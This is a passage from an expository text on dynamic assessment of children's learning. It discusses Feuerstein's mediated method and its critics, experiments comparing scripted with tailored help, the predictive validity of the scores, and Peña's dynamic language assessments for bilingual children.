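The designers planned how the later problems differ from the sample. The objects, the relationship between them, or the reasoning required can change. So can what Feuerstein called the modality, which is whether the same problem is presented in pictures, numbers or words. If Sami had kept failing, the examiner could have told him that a red plate goes with a red cup and asked what goes with a blue cup. If he had solved that, she could no longer have concluded from his failure with the shapes that he was incapable of the reasoning.

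The examiner's diagnosis has only modest support. Sami may have succeeded because he had two questions to answer, or because he had been looking at the same four boxes for several minutes. Some people who take Guthke's test correct themselves after being told only to think again, but the examiner can't take Sami back to the start and try that. His success on the next problem makes her explanation more plausible, and so would the same kind of mistake on a different test, such as the one with the dots. This is one reason for giving several tests that draw on overlapping skills.

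### Why there is usually no unaided pretest

Budoff compared scores from before and after coaching, so he needed an initial test without help. Feuerstein and colleagues advise against starting this way with individual children, because the frustration of failing alone may last into the rest of the session and limit how much the child can change. They also report that children tend to repeat a wrong answer even after someone has corrected it, as if having given it once made it more acceptable. A pretest could therefore strengthen the mistakes the examiner is about to work on.

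They prefer to work out the starting point by watching the child work and from what parents, teachers and earlier examiners report. The examiner looks for contradictions between these sources. In one of their examples, a psychologist describes a child with an IQ of 55 as incapable of abstract thinking, although the child has learned to read, write and do basic arithmetic. The psychologist attributes this to strong motivation. Feuerstein's examiner would suspect that the label is wrong and choose tasks that might disprove it.

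Their practice is less strict than this advice. Several of the tests begin with little or no help.

- In the Complex Figure test, the child copies an elaborate geometric design with minimal guidance and draws it from memory a few minutes later. The examiner then goes over the mistakes and teaches a better way of organizing the drawing, and the child copies it and draws it from memory again.
- In the word memory test, the examiner gives no help for the first three or four attempts.
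- The number series test has a pretest, a learning phase and two versions of a posttest.

Leaving out the pretest makes it harder to say how much the child has changed. If Sami solves the second problem alone, he may have learned to check two features, or he may have been able to solve such problems all along and slipped on the first. Carl Haywood and David Tzuriel, who both use mediated assessment, accept that some ordinary measurement is necessary. In *Reliability, Validity and Educational Use of the Cognitive Abilities Profile*, Deutsch (2017) reports their argument that a test must give consistent results without help before anyone can credit mediation with a change in the score. Otherwise, the change might be chance variation.

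### A profile instead of a score

The examiner reports a profile of modifiability, which has three parts. The first describes whether the change occurred in the child's knowledge and strategies, a particular cognitive function, feelings and energy, or speed and accuracy. The second describes the quality of the change, including whether it lasted, whether it held when the child's mood or the setting changed, and whether the child could adapt it and apply it to different problems. The third describes how much help, and what kind, the child needed to make the change and then maintain it.

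Sami's profile might record that he learned to look for more than one feature after a single explanation. It might also record that he did the same with new shapes, stopped when a third feature appeared, and needed only a question about how to check his work to start again. A teacher could use this, but it wouldn't show whether Sami did better than the next pupil.

Feuerstein and colleagues deliberately compare a child with himself. They call their work assessment rather than measurement, which they think is better suited to stable things than to human thinking. They acknowledge that the profile relies on the subjective judgment of a well-trained professional.

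Feuerstein and his colleagues do not want readers to treat the profile as a limit on how much a child can change. A child who changed only a little in the session might change more with different help, or with more time for the new habits to settle. They replaced "Potential" in the device's name with "Propensity" because they thought "potential" suggested a fixed quantity, while "propensity" suggested an inclination to change.

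This protects children from permanent labels, but it also makes the theory hard to test. Improvement counts as evidence that a child is modifiable, while failure to improve is taken to mean that the examiner hasn't yet found the right help. The same reasoning is more practical in the group version of the device, in which an examiner teaches a class with posters or transparencies and the pupils then work mostly alone. Feuerstein and colleagues treat success on the group version as a good sign for school, but insist that pupils who do badly be assessed individually before anyone draws conclusions about their modifiability. A school could use the group version as a cheap first screening if it followed up low scores with this individual assessment.

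### What two raters see in the same video

The assessment depends heavily on the examiner's judgment, so it matters whether two examiners would judge alike. Tzuriel and Samuels (2000), in *Dynamic Assessment of Learning Potential*, gave eight tests from the device to 35 young adolescents. Some had a diagnosis of learning disability, some had what their schools called an educable mental handicap, and some were achieving normally. The researchers filmed each case for 8 to 15 hours, and raters later judged the recordings.

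Raters agreed moderately on which cognitive functions were deficient and on which types of mediation the examiner had used. They agreed less on non-intellective factors, which concern motivation and feelings more than reasoning. This is a problem for Feuerstein, who gave the child's reaction to a neutral examiner as a major reason for changing the procedure. The adolescents were a mixed group, which probably made agreement easier, because raters can tell very different children apart more reliably than similar ones.

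The raters could give a zero when they couldn't observe a behaviour, and agreement generally rose when the researchers left the zeros out. The higher figures aren't necessarily better, because leaving out zeros can exclude real disagreements about what happened. For example, one rater might give Sami a zero for planning because she thinks nothing in the session called for it, while another thinks he planned well. Deutsch, who spent many years training and supervising people in this kind of assessment, suspects that some raters don't know what a given deficiency looks like in practice, and that its name doesn't always make this clear.

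She also describes two earlier studies. Samuels, Tzuriel and Malloy-Miller (1989) found 87.6% agreement among raters on deficient functions and 91.6% on the amount and type of mediation. The examiners in that study gave help only to correct the child's performance, so rating may have been easier than with the full method. Vaught and Haywood (1990), by contrast, found low agreement on two of the tests.

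Percentages like these can overstate reliability because raters agree on some children by chance. Suppose two raters each judge a deficiency to be present in 90% of the children. If they picked those children at random, they would still agree on 82% of the children (0.9 × 0.9 for a shared yes, plus 0.1 × 0.1 for a shared no). An agreement of 87.6% would then be only about a third of the way from chance to perfect agreement (5.6/18 = 0.31). If each rater said yes for half of the children, chance agreement would be 50%, and 87.6% would be three quarters of the way.

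Even if raters agreed perfectly about a recording, another examiner might have drawn out a different performance from the child. How much this matters depends on how much examiners differ. In an invented example, differences between children account for 4 units of variance, differences in what a particular session draws out account for 2, and disagreement between raters accounts for 4. Raters who watch the same video share the first two sources, so their agreement is 6/10, or 0.60. If a different examiner and a different rater saw the child each time, only the first source would be shared, and agreement would fall to 4/10, or 0.40. On these assumptions, agreement about a video is an upper limit on agreement between separate sessions. In the largest of the three studies, agreement about videos was only moderate.

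Feuerstein and colleagues acknowledge that the individual procedure varies between examinees, examiners and sessions, which makes results difficult to compare even for the same person. They recommend the more structured group version for research, though they find it less revealing.

### Budoff's objection and the replies

Budoff objected that nobody can tell the examiner's contribution apart from the student's understanding, and his objection applies to Sami's session. The examiner told Sami that the puzzle contained two questions. He still had to answer them, but she had identified them for him, which he couldn't do himself.

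According to Deutsch, the critics Fredi Büchel and Ursula Scharnhorst also argue that repeating the test can't confirm the first result if nobody can separate the mediator's part in a performance from the learner's. Feuerstein agreed in 1988 that the device has neither test-retest reliability nor internal consistency, which is the tendency of a test's parts to give similar results. He didn't consider this a defect, because he wanted the second result to differ from the first and hadn't chosen the tests to measure a single ability.

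Feuerstein and colleagues reply to Budoff in a similar way, holding the examiner at least as responsible for the change as the child. If the two produce the change together, it makes little sense to ask how much of it is due to the child. Poehner defends this position with Vygotsky's ideas, which Elkonin interpreted to mean that interaction is the source of development and not merely an outside influence on it. On that view, subtracting the examiner's contribution would not give a measure of the child's own ability.

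The reply works if the purpose is to help Sami develop, but it doesn't help a school that wants to know how he will manage next year, because he will be working with a different partner then. Feuerstein's own account of motivation adds to this problem. At first, the child works mainly to please the examiner, and his performance drops markedly if she loses interest. He starts to enjoy the task for its own sake only later, so some of what an examiner sees early in a session depends on her presence.

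According to Feuerstein and colleagues, the examiner is also highly motivated to see the child succeed because his success reflects on her ability. They consider this an advantage, and it probably is for the child. But the examiner also judges whether the change was real and how large it was, and she may well overrate both the child's progress and her own part in it.

The procedure answers Budoff's objection better than the theory does. After the sample problem, Sami worked alone on problems he hadn't seen. When he chose the right size and stripes without a word from the examiner, that answer was his own. A skill he used a month later with somebody else would be even more clearly his. If the assessment ended with unfamiliar problems, given later by a second person who didn't know how the session had gone, it would meet most of that objection without restricting the help. Feuerstein's criteria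 of lasting and transferable change support this approach, but the examiner who gave the help normally judges whether they are met.

It is unclear whether changes in the session predict anything at school. Feuerstein and colleagues raise this question but respond by asking under what conditions anyone can and should test for validity. One reason to hesitate appears in Elliott and colleagues' example of Olivia, who is struggling at school but shows much untapped ability in a dynamic assessment. If nothing changes in her classroom, she will probably go on struggling, and the prediction will look wrong even if the assessment was right. Elliott and colleagues also quote Haywood, who had little interest in predicting that a child would fail and wanted to know how to defeat the prediction.

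To test a claim about Olivia, somebody has to give her the help the assessment recommends and compare her progress with that of similar children who didn't get it. This is difficult, but Feuerstein's theory doesn't rule it out.

### Unclear concepts and limited use

Critics also find the concepts vague, and some of the deficient functions on the list do overlap. "Unplanned, impulsive, and unsystematic exploratory behavior" is listed under taking in information, and "impulsive, random, unplanned behavior" under giving an answer, so an examiner who sees Sami point too quickly could record either. His mistake also fits two other functions on the list, a narrow mental field and an inability to consider two sources of information at once. Raters who see the same behaviour can therefore disagree about what to call it, which may partly explain why agreement on the videos was only moderate.

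Feuerstein and colleagues concede that the division into phases is somewhat artificial, since mental activity is a single whole, but they find it useful for working out what to do next. That is a reasonable argument for using the phases to give an examiner ideas, but a weaker one for using them as terms in reports that other people have to read.

The list could also lead an examiner to describe a child like Tom as having a deficiency. The nearest entry is probably a failure to define the problem properly, but Tom had no general difficulty defining problems. He had only carried over a sensible rule from another game. Feuerstein and colleagues describe the functions as deficiencies to direct attention to what needs changing, and they argue that listing strengths would encourage a fixed view of the child. A list of weaknesses seems at least as likely to do that.

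Elliott and colleagues conclude that the device has largely failed to establish itself in education. They repeat the complaint about unclear concepts and add that teachers find the language inaccessible. They also think Feuerstein's theory and tests have not kept up with three decades of progress in psychology, though they say he has considerably influenced how psychologists and teachers think about children's ability. One of them, Resing, develops scripted tests, but their criticisms don't depend on a preference for scripts.

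The method also requires considerable training and time. Deutsch reports that British educational psychologists who answered a survey in 2000 had trouble finding both. Their services usually expected them to finish a test in one session, but a full assessment with the device can take many hours. She adds that teachers rarely have the background to carry out recommendations about cognitive functions, so even a good profile may have little effect after the psychologist leaves.

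The most damaging evidence is about the teaching that follows the assessment. Feuerstein expected that an examiner could identify weak cognitive functions, that teaching could strengthen them, and that schoolwork would then improve. Elliott and colleagues cite Kearns and Fuchs's 2013 review of 50 studies of cognitively focused teaching for struggling children. Few of the studies showed that it worked, and fewer still when the children didn't also get ordinary academic teaching. Training often improves performance on the trained task in the laboratory, but the gains tend not to carry over to the classroom. Because the review covers many programmes besides Feuerstein's, it doesn't show whether his own works. But it suggests that if Sami's profile shows he overlooks features, his teacher would do better to help him with this in his mathematics lessons than to give him more puzzles.

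The little support that exists comes largely from case studies. Lebeer and János, for example, describe three cases of children with disabilities in mainstream schools and the kind and amount of mediation each child needed. In 2003, Elliott called for controlled studies comparing the progress of children whose teaching followed a dynamic assessment with that of children whose teaching followed an ordinary one. By 2018, Elliott and colleagues had found no such studies.

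## Experiments with preschool children that compared scripted and tailored help

The controlled studies that Elliott called for would have to follow children through months of teaching, but a few sessions are enough to compare how similar children do after getting different kinds of help during an assessment. In the 1980s, researchers at Vanderbilt University in Nashville and at the University of Calgary made this comparison with preschool children who had disabilities or seemed likely to struggle at school. In both experiments, the children who got Feuerstein's tailored help did better. Research on which scores predict later schoolwork favours scripted help, but both findings could be right.

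### The Vanderbilt experiment

Vanderbilt University's *Learning Potential Assessment for Preschool Children* (1983) compared three kinds of assessment with 60 preschoolers who had a mild intellectual disability or were at risk of doing badly at school. Some children took a static test, some got graduated prompts, and some got mediation in Feuerstein's narrower sense.

Children in both groups that got help showed an ability to learn that the static test had not revealed. On a transfer task, the mediated children did better than those who got prompts and those who got no help. The researchers found that time spent in training did not account for the results.

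The lead over the static group shows only that teaching helps. The lead over the prompted group is more interesting, and one would expect it to appear on a transfer task. Suppose Maya gets the second hint for the bead item, looks at the whole row, and finds the blue card. The examiner then goes on to the next item. An examiner who followed Feuerstein would stop to ask Maya what had helped her and where else she might need to look at a whole row, because the help is supposed to reach beyond the current task. Maya would solve the bead item either way, but discussing it would prepare her better for a different puzzle.

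Training time was worth checking because an examiner who holds such conversations may well take longer, and any extra teaching might raise scores. The researchers ruled out longer sessions as the explanation, but this does not fully rule out more teaching. In the same ten minutes, one child may sit puzzling between short hints while another listens to explanations for most of the session.

They also recorded how often the children were off task, which is relevant to Feuerstein's complaint about neutral examiners. If a warm, interested adult keeps a four-year-old on task, some of the advantage of mediation comes from the adult's manner, and an examiner could read a fixed list of hints just as warmly.

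How to interpret the result also depends on how freely the mediators could choose what to do. An examiner can plan in advance to introduce the materials, teach a rule and ask the child to explain it, and then adapt little except the pace and the number of repetitions. If the Vanderbilt mediators worked like this, the experiment compared a scripted lesson with scripted hints. The project's published summary calls the method "mediation" but does not describe what the examiners could vary, so the result supports teaching over hints more firmly than it supports improvising over following a script.

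The summary also ranks the groups but doesn't report the size of the differences between them. The number of children gives a rough lower limit on the mediated group's lead. If each group had 20 children and the researchers used an ordinary two-group test at the 5% level, without adjusting for earlier scores, the mediated group must have led by at least 0.64 standard deviations to count as significantly better. If the true advantage were half a standard deviation, only about a third of such experiments would detect it. Those that did would overstate it, at about 0.85 on average, so a small experiment that finds a difference is a poor guide to its size.

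### Counting the children whom the hints missed

The Vanderbilt researchers also classified each child as a learner or a nonlearner. A classification like this could help show how many children are like Tom.

Such an experiment cannot show whether a particular child would have done better with the other kind of help, because each child got only one. But if the children were assigned at random, the two groups should be alike on average, and a difference in the share of learners is evidence about the hints. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 12 of 20 prompted children and 16 of 20 mediated children count as learners. Then the hints missed, on net, about one child in five whom mediation would have found. If mediation also missed a few children whom the hints would have found, perhaps because they disliked being questioned, the hints missed more than one in five.

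With 20 children in each group, the estimate's 95% confidence interval would run from −8% to 48%, so the data would be consistent with anything from no children like Tom to nearly half. To narrow the interval to about ten percentage points either side of the estimate, the researchers would need about 150 children in each group.

### The Calgary experiment

Missiuna's master's thesis in Calgary, *Dynamic assessment of preschool children with special needs* (1986), compared mediation with instruction. A 1989 article with the same title gives the results for 37 children.

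The children took the Children's Analogical Thinking Modifiability Test, which Tzuriel co-wrote. They did a first set of problems, got help with a second, and then did a third. On the second set, 21 children got help that was tailored to their difficulties and emphasized strategies they could use elsewhere. The other 16 got prewritten instructions when they needed help.

An invented problem shows how scripted and tailored help might differ. A big red square goes with a small red square, so what goes with a big blue circle? Nadia picks a small red circle, which has the right size and shape but the wrong colour. A scripted instruction to look at the sizes would not help her, because she already has the size right. An examiner who responds to the mistake can tell her that the size and shape are right and ask her to check the colour. If Nadia then picks the small blue circle, the examiner can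 ask why it has to be blue.

After the teaching, the children who had got contingent help did significantly better on the final problems, while those who had got the prepared instructions did no better than before. The researchers suggested that specific feedback and justification in the mediation had made the difference. Specific feedback would mean, for example, telling Nadia which features were right, while general feedback would mean telling her only that she was wrong. Justification meant attention to why the steps lead to the solution.

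One weakness of the comparison is that the two groups may not have been equivalent at the start. The researchers found them nearly identical in composition and first scores, but this is less reassuring than it would be in most educational research, because dynamic assessment assumes that children with the same solo score can differ widely in what they do with help. If Vygotsky was right about this, the groups could have had the same first scores and still differed in what the experiment measured. The problem is worse if the first problems were too hard for most of the children, since a child who almost understands analogies and one who is far from understanding them would both score close to zero.

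It is also surprising that the prepared instructions had no effect. Budoff's pupils improved after scripted coaching, although they were older and may have gained from practice alone. The Vanderbilt children showed new ability after graduated prompts. The Calgary instructions may have been poor ones for these children, in which case the experiment shows that tailored help works better than a weak script. A script written after watching where the 16 children went wrong might have worked much better.

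It is also unclear whether the two groups got the same amount of teaching, since children got the prepared instructions only when they needed assistance. A child who can't solve analogies may not ask for help or look stuck, and may, like Nadia, happily put down the wrong block.

### Separating what the help contained from whether it was tailored

The most important problem with the Calgary experiment is that its two groups differed both in whether the help depended on the children's mistakes and in whether it emphasized general strategies. The researchers tried only two of the four possible combinations, so even with hundreds of children in each group, they could not have separated the effects of these two differences.

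| | Help with the problem at hand | Help that also emphasizes general strategies |
|---|---|---|
| Written in advance | 16 children | nobody |
| Depends on the child's mistakes | nobody | 21 children |

Two explanations fit the result. Perhaps the examiner had to see Nadia's mistake to help her. Or perhaps any child would have improved after being told, "Check the size, then the shape, then the colour," which the examiner could have said to everyone without looking at what they had done. Budoff's trainers taught something similar to whole groups. If the second explanation is right, children given a scripted lesson in strategies, the empty top right cell, would have done as well as the 21.

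Filling the empty cells would settle this in principle, but it's difficult to keep the content equal when one examiner follows a script and the other doesn't. A neater method is to pair the children. An examiner gives Nadia whatever help seems appropriate, and somebody writes down everything the examiner says. Another child, Peter, then gets the same help at the same points, whatever mistakes he makes. Both children have had the same teaching, and they differ only in whether it suited them.

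This design has its own flaw, because it is confusing to be told to check the colour when you have just got it right. Peter's help might be worse than an ordinary script, which at least makes sense to most children. The experiment would then exaggerate the advantage of tailoring, so the researchers would need a third group that gets a good standard lesson.

Fixed rules could also supply much of the specific feedback and justification that the Calgary researchers credited. A designer can list the possible wrong blocks in Nadia's problem and write specific feedback for each, as Randall and Urbanski did for the verb forms in their Spanish program. Carlson and Wiedl asked standard questions about why an answer was right. Fixed rules would still fail for children like Tom, whose reason for a wrong answer isn't visible in the answer, but neither experiment measured how often that happens.

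Tzuriel (2000), in *Dynamic assessment of young children*, reviewed the wider literature and reported that mediation is more effective than other approaches, including graduated prompts. He is not a neutral judge, since he co-authored the Calgary test and has long used Feuerstein's methods. The more serious problem is that mediation, as its advocates define it, always includes an attempt to teach something general, so even many comparisons of mediation with hints can't separate the effect of the general teaching from that of the tailoring.

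### Which scores predict later achievement

A school may care more about how a child will do next year than about how well she does at the end of a session. A 2008 review by Erin Caffrey, Douglas Fuchs and Lynn Fuchs covered 24 studies that related dynamic assessments to later achievement in subjects such as reading, writing and mathematics. Static and dynamic scores correlated about equally with later achievement. When researchers used both scores in one equation to predict achievement, the dynamic scores explained some variance that the static scores did not.

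In their review, *Characteristics of dynamic assessments of word reading skills*, Wood, Biggs and Molnar (2023) also compared kinds of help. They report that scores predicted later achievement better when the help was non-contingent, which here includes graduated prompts. They treat the finding as a comparison of interventionist with interactionist assessment. The match is close but not exact, since programs like Randall and Urbanski's give contingent help from a script.

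Comparisons like this are mostly between different studies, so the children, the subjects and the later tests can differ along with the help. Wood and colleagues had the same problem in a preprint that analyzed 35 studies, with 6,683 children and 192 correlations between dynamic tests of early reading skills and ordinary tests of word reading. They found no unscripted procedures to include. Twenty of the studies used graduated prompts and 15 taught the children before a final test. Correlations were significantly stronger for graduated prompts. Wood and colleagues had expected this because prompts are more tightly structured, while teaching before a retest leaves the examiner more room to adapt.

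Another possible explanation is that the formats tended to go with different skills. Tests of decoding (working out how to read a word from its letters) predicted better than tests of learning which sound goes with which symbol. In one included study, by Aravena and colleagues in 2018, 71 children were taught and then tested. Their word reading correlated at 0.02 to 0.21 with learning symbols, and at 0.24 and 0.39 with decoding. If researchers more often use the teaching format for symbols, that format will look worse than it is. Wood and colleagues also cite an earlier review by Dixon and colleagues that found no difference in how accurately the formats classified children with reading disorders.

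Resing's claim about hint counts left open whether dynamic scores add anything to what a school already knows. In her dissertation, *A comparison of dynamic assessment and progress monitoring*, Caffrey tested dynamic scores against a demanding alternative. She gave 120 children in kindergarten and first grade a dynamic assessment in the autumn, then short weekly reading tests that measured their starting level and rate of improvement over five weeks. In the spring she tested their reading and spelling.

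For the 25 kindergarten children, the starting level on the weekly tests explained the most unique variance (the part no other predictor accounts for) in all four spring scores. The dynamic assessment added to the prediction of word reading and of sounding out unfamiliar words. Among the 95 first-graders, the dynamic assessment was the best predictor of those two skills, while the weekly tests better predicted reading fluency. Dynamic scores can therefore add information even when a school has other good measures, but how much they add depends on the children's age and the skill. Dixon and colleagues found a similar spread across 18 studies, in which dynamic tests of decoding and awareness of speech sounds explained between 1% and 21% more variance in later word reading than static tests did.

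### Why the most effective help may not predict best

Help can raise children's scores a great deal and also make those scores less useful for prediction. A correlation depends on whether the children who score high now also score high later, and the average score doesn't affect it. If an examiner's help added three points to every child's score, the correlation with next year's marks would stay the same.

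Help raises some children's scores more than others'. Suppose five children could each take the same test twice, once with each kind of help, without the first session affecting the second. This is impossible in practice, and the figures are invented.

| Child | Score with scripted help | Score with tailored help | School mark next year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ines | 2 | 7 | 40 |
| Tom | 3 | 9 | 50 |
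| Paul | 5 | 7 | 60 |
| Maya | 6 | 8 | 70 |
| Ruth | 9 | 9 | 80 |

The children average 5 with scripted help and 8 with tailored help, so tailored help brings out more ability. But the scripted scores correlate with school marks at 0.98, and the tailored scores at only 0.47. Tom scores 9 in the session but gets a mark of 50 at school. The examiner cleared up his confusion about the cards, but his teacher, who has a class of thirty, doesn't clear up similar confusions.

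Now suppose that Tom has a teacher who asks him why he gave a wrong answer, and his mark is 80 instead of 50. If nothing else changes, the correlation falls to 0.60 for the scripted scores and rises to 0.90 for the tailored ones. One mark makes an unrealistically large difference with only five children, but with any number, each kind of score predicts best in schools that give children the kind of help they had in the assessment. Olivia, the struggling pupil whom Elliott and colleagues describe, is in Tom's original position.

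Schools also usually measure achievement with static tests, in which nobody clears up a child's misunderstandings. Scripted dynamic assessment resembles these tests more than tailored assessment does. A child who misunderstands standard instructions, or freezes when a stranger reads them out, loses marks on both the scripted assessment and the later school test. Scripted scores may therefore predict achievement better partly because both tests are unfair to the same children.

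Differences between examiners weaken prediction too. If error in the scores is unrelated to later achievement, then

observed correlation = correlation without examiner and chance error × √dependability

In the earlier invented example, scores from one examiner had a dependability of 0.50 with tailored help and 0.67 with scripted help. If both kinds of score would correlate at 0.60 with later achievement without measurement error, the observed correlations would be 0.42 and 0.49. Tailored scores would need an error-free correlation of 0.69 to match the observed correlation of scripted scores. A school that used the same examiner for every child would close some of this gap.

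How much prediction matters depends on the decision. Elliott and colleagues distinguish between assessing children to classify them, to predict how they will do, and to plan their teaching. Many American schools now try to give struggling children extra help early, at several levels of intensity, without waiting for years of failure. Some researchers have proposed dynamic assessment as a quick way to choose the level, and a scripted score that ranks children well would suit this purpose. But once Nadia is in a small group, her teacher needs to know that she overlooks colour when thinking about size, which can't be learned from her rank.

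A single experiment could test both questions if researchers randomly assigned children to scripted or tailored help, compared their performance straight afterwards, and then followed them at school for a year. Researchers need about 64 children per group for an 80% chance of detecting an advantage of half a standard deviation in performance. But they need about 415 per group, or 830 in all, for the same chance of telling a correlation of 0.55 from one of 0.40, and half of those children would need individual, improvised help.

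## Speech and language assessment: tailored teaching within a fixed session plan

Speech and language therapists have to give help that brings out what a child can learn and produce results comparable enough for a school to decide who gets therapy. Elizabeth Peña, who studies language disorders in children from minority backgrounds, developed a compromise with colleagues. They fix the tests and the goals and length of each lesson. The clinician adapts her teaching within the lesson, then rates the child's response on a set scale.

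### Why a bilingual child's low score is ambiguous

Lucía, a hypothetical four-year-old, speaks Spanish at home and hears English at preschool. A therapist shows her pictures and asks what each one is. For the umbrella Lucía says "for the rain", and for the bus she says "we go to my grandma". Both answers count as wrong, and her score is low.

She may have a language disorder, a lasting difficulty in learning language that would also affect her Spanish and require therapy. Or she may have had little exposure to English, or little experience with adults who ask what things are called. Laing and Kamhi (2003) describe both overdiagnosis and underdiagnosis of language problems as common among poor children from ethnic minorities.

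The exposure explanation is quite plausible for naming tests. *Reducing Test Bias Through Dynamic Assessment of Children's Word Learning Ability* (Peña, Iglesias and Lidz, 2001) cites a study in which Puerto Rican mothers used very few nouns with their one-year-olds. It also cites an account of African American families in the rural South, where adults seldom asked small children for single names but often asked them for comparisons and explanations. A child with that experience might well describe a bus instead of naming it when a stranger points at one.

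Testing Lucía in Spanish as well would help, but she may know some words only in one language and some only in the other, and the published norms rarely come from children like her. Another approach is to teach her something and watch how she learns it. *A new dynamic word learning task to diagnose language disorder*, which concerns French-speaking children, summarizes evidence that children with a language disorder have trouble learning new words, while bilingual children without one seem to learn them much as monolingual children do.

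### Three methods applied to the same child

In their tutorial for therapists, *Dynamic assessment of diverse children*, Gutiérrez-Clellen and Peña (2001) point out that dynamic methods vary greatly and that clinicians have little information for choosing between them. They discuss testing the limits, graduated prompting and test-teach-retest, and prefer the last for distinguishing a language difference from a disorder. Lucía's answer about the bus helps to explain why.

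A therapist who tests the limits would go back to the picture, ask Lucía about her answer, and explain that the test requires a one-word answer. If Lucía then says "bus", she knew the word and had misunderstood the task. If she says nothing, the therapist learns only that she lacks the word, which fits either explanation.

With graduated prompting, the therapist might first say that people ride in the object, then that the word starts with "b", and finally say the word itself. The number of prompts shows how much support Lucía currently needs, which helps in deciding where to start therapy. But a child who has never heard the word needs every prompt, with or without a disorder. The count becomes more informative over a long series of items, if it falls as the child learns.

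In test-teach-retest, the therapist teaches Lucía that things have names and that names are useful, then checks whether she starts naming pictures that weren't in the lesson. A child who has only lacked experience should learn this quickly. The therapist also watches her learn for half an hour or more, which turned out to matter at least as much as the second test.

### Teaching children about "special names"

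In their word-learning study, Peña and colleagues worked with 79 children aged about four in Head Start, the American government's preschool programme for poor families. Most were Latino and the rest African American. At one centre, 55 children got two half-hour lessons between two rounds of tests. At a nearby centre, 24 children followed the usual curriculum, which was the same at both centres. The researchers couldn't assign children at random, but the two groups scored similarly at the start.

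The researchers checked the assessment against five other sources: the parents' and teacher's opinions, a developmental inventory, and two observations of the child talking to other children at play. They classed children who failed at least three as having low language ability. About ten of the 55 taught children were in this group, and some of them were probably at the low end of normal rather than disordered.

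The mediators taught two children at a time and followed a script for the aims, toys and main steps. They began by saying that the lesson was about "special names", and asked whether the child would answer to the wrong name. Then they played with toy cars, with the petrol station in view but out of reach, so that the children had to ask for it. At the end they reviewed the lesson and told each child what he or she had done well, such as waiting for directions. Within this plan, they responded to what each child said or did. If Lucía asked for "the thing for the cars", a mediator could discuss with her how anyone would know which thing she meant.

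On the naming test, where the average for the general population is 100, typically developing children who had the lessons rose from 72.8 to 83.6. The taught children with low language ability barely changed, from 65.8 to 66.0, and typically developing children without lessons fell slightly, from 75.4 to 71.4. Some test words had come up in the lessons, so the researchers also scored the test without them. On the remaining words, the taught typically developing children went from 7.7 correct names to 13.1, while the taught children with low language ability went from 2.5 to 2.0. The typically developing children had therefore learned something they could apply to new pictures.

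During each lesson, the mediators rated 13 of the child's behaviours, such as correcting oneself or persisting when frustrated, as happening none, some or most of the time. After the second lesson, they rated how much effort they had needed to put in, how flexibly the child responded, and how well the child carried a strategy over to the next activity. The researchers combined all these ratings into one modifiability score.

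The table shows how well several measures classified the taught children when anyone more than one standard deviation below average counted as having a problem. The first column of results gives sensitivity, and the second gives specificity, the share of children without a problem whom the test correctly identifies as not having one.

| Measure | Low-ability children caught | Typical children cleared |
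|---|---|---|
| Naming, before the lessons | 9 of 9 | 4 of 43 |
| Naming, after the lessons | 10 of 10 | 26 of 42 |
| Describing, before the lessons | 7 of 8 | 34 of 43 |
| Mediators' ratings | 7 of 9 | 42 of 44 |

A school that relied on the first naming test would have sent 39 of 43 typical children for help they didn't need. Retesting after the lessons cut that number to 16. The ratings cut it to 2 but missed 2 of the 9 children with low ability. The researchers then used a statistical procedure to choose the best combination of measures. It selected the naming score after the lessons first and the ratings second. Together, these classified 48 of the 52 children correctly.

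The combination found seven of the nine low-ability children and wrongly flagged only two others. That made it right for 48 of the 52 children, but calling every child typical would have been right for 43. With only nine low-ability children in the sample, the true share of such children it would find could be anywhere from about 45% to 94%.

The naming test was also a weak baseline. The describing test asks questions such as what an umbrella is for, which Lucía could answer. Without any teaching, it correctly identified 7 of the 8 children with language difficulties and 34 of the 43 without. A therapist with no time for lessons could gain a good deal by choosing a better static test.

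There is little evidence that the ratings of children are reliable. A student from outside the study scored eight recorded lessons and agreed with the original scores 87.5% of the time, but she was scoring how the mediators taught, not how the children responded. For the ratings of children, the researchers trained the mediators on videos until they agreed 90% of the time, and reported that the 13 items were consistent with one another (coefficients of 0.82 and 0.85). But a mediator who likes a cheerful child may rate her generously on every item, which would also make the items consistent.

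### Storytelling before and after teaching

Peña's group went on to use stories, which give a clinician more to work on than single words. In *Dynamic Assessment of School-Age Children's Narrative Ability*, Peña, Gillam and colleagues (2006) had children make up a story for a wordless picture book. They wanted a different book for the second test, so that children couldn't improve just by repeating themselves, but one book might be easier than the other. To check, they first had 58 first- and second-graders tell a story for each of two books. The scores for the stories' content and language had good internal consistency for both books.

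In the second experiment, 71 children took part in the assessment itself. They told a story, had two short lessons on storytelling, and then told another story for the other book. *Using Mediated Learning Experience in Dynamic Assessment*, Peña's training webinar for therapists, gives examples of what a clinician might say in such a lesson. For example, the clinician might explain that telling stories in order helps everyone know what happened. This is the part of Feuerstein's mediation that gives the child a reason to care.

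Typically developing children who had the lessons improved more than children with a language disorder, and more than typical children without lessons. The first story was a poor indicator of who had a disorder. The second story was better, and the modifiability ratings were the best single measure. The ratings alone had a sensitivity of 93% and a specificity of 82% (Petersen, Chanthongthip and colleagues, 2017, *Dynamic Assessment of Narratives*). Together, the ratings and the second story classified every child correctly.

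So the classification here depended mostly on the ratings, which were the most subjective part of the procedure. The first experiment showed that the story scores were reliable, but Petersen and colleagues note that Peña's narrative studies did not report whether two raters would agree about a child's modifiability. They set out to check this and to make the procedure quicker.

### Less freedom for the examiner and the same accuracy

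Petersen and colleagues tested 42 bilingual children in their first years of school, 10 of whom had a language disorder. Each child had two sessions in English, of about 25 minutes each, on consecutive days. The child heard a short story and retold it, the examiner taught for 15 to 20 minutes, and the child then retold a different story.

The examiners had much less freedom than Peña's mediators, and their help was closer to a fixed rule than to free choice. They taught whatever parts of a story the child had left out, such as the problem or the ending, along with linking words like "because". If the child forgot the problem while retelling, the examiner asked what the problem was. If that failed, the examiner said the sentence and had the child repeat it.

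The examiners, who didn't know which children had a disorder, answered six questions about the lesson. They then answered a seventh about the child's overall ability to learn this kind of language, which they scored 0, 1 or 2. After one session, a score of 0 or 1 on the seventh question identified all 10 children with a disorder and wrongly flagged 4 of the other 32. The scores from both sessions together classified every child correctly. The seventh question might not work as well alone, because the examiners had just answered the other six.

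Improvement from the first retelling to the second did not help with diagnosis. In the first session, the children with a disorder gained 4.9 points out of a possible 33 and the others gained 4.6. Petersen and colleagues suggest that story structure is easy enough to learn that, with so much support, nearly everyone improves for a few minutes. But the children with a disorder needed more teaching. Their first round took about 11 minutes on average, compared with under 8 for the rest. Teaching time alone was a fair guide to diagnosis, correctly classifying 8 of the 10 children with a disorder and 26 of the 32 without one.

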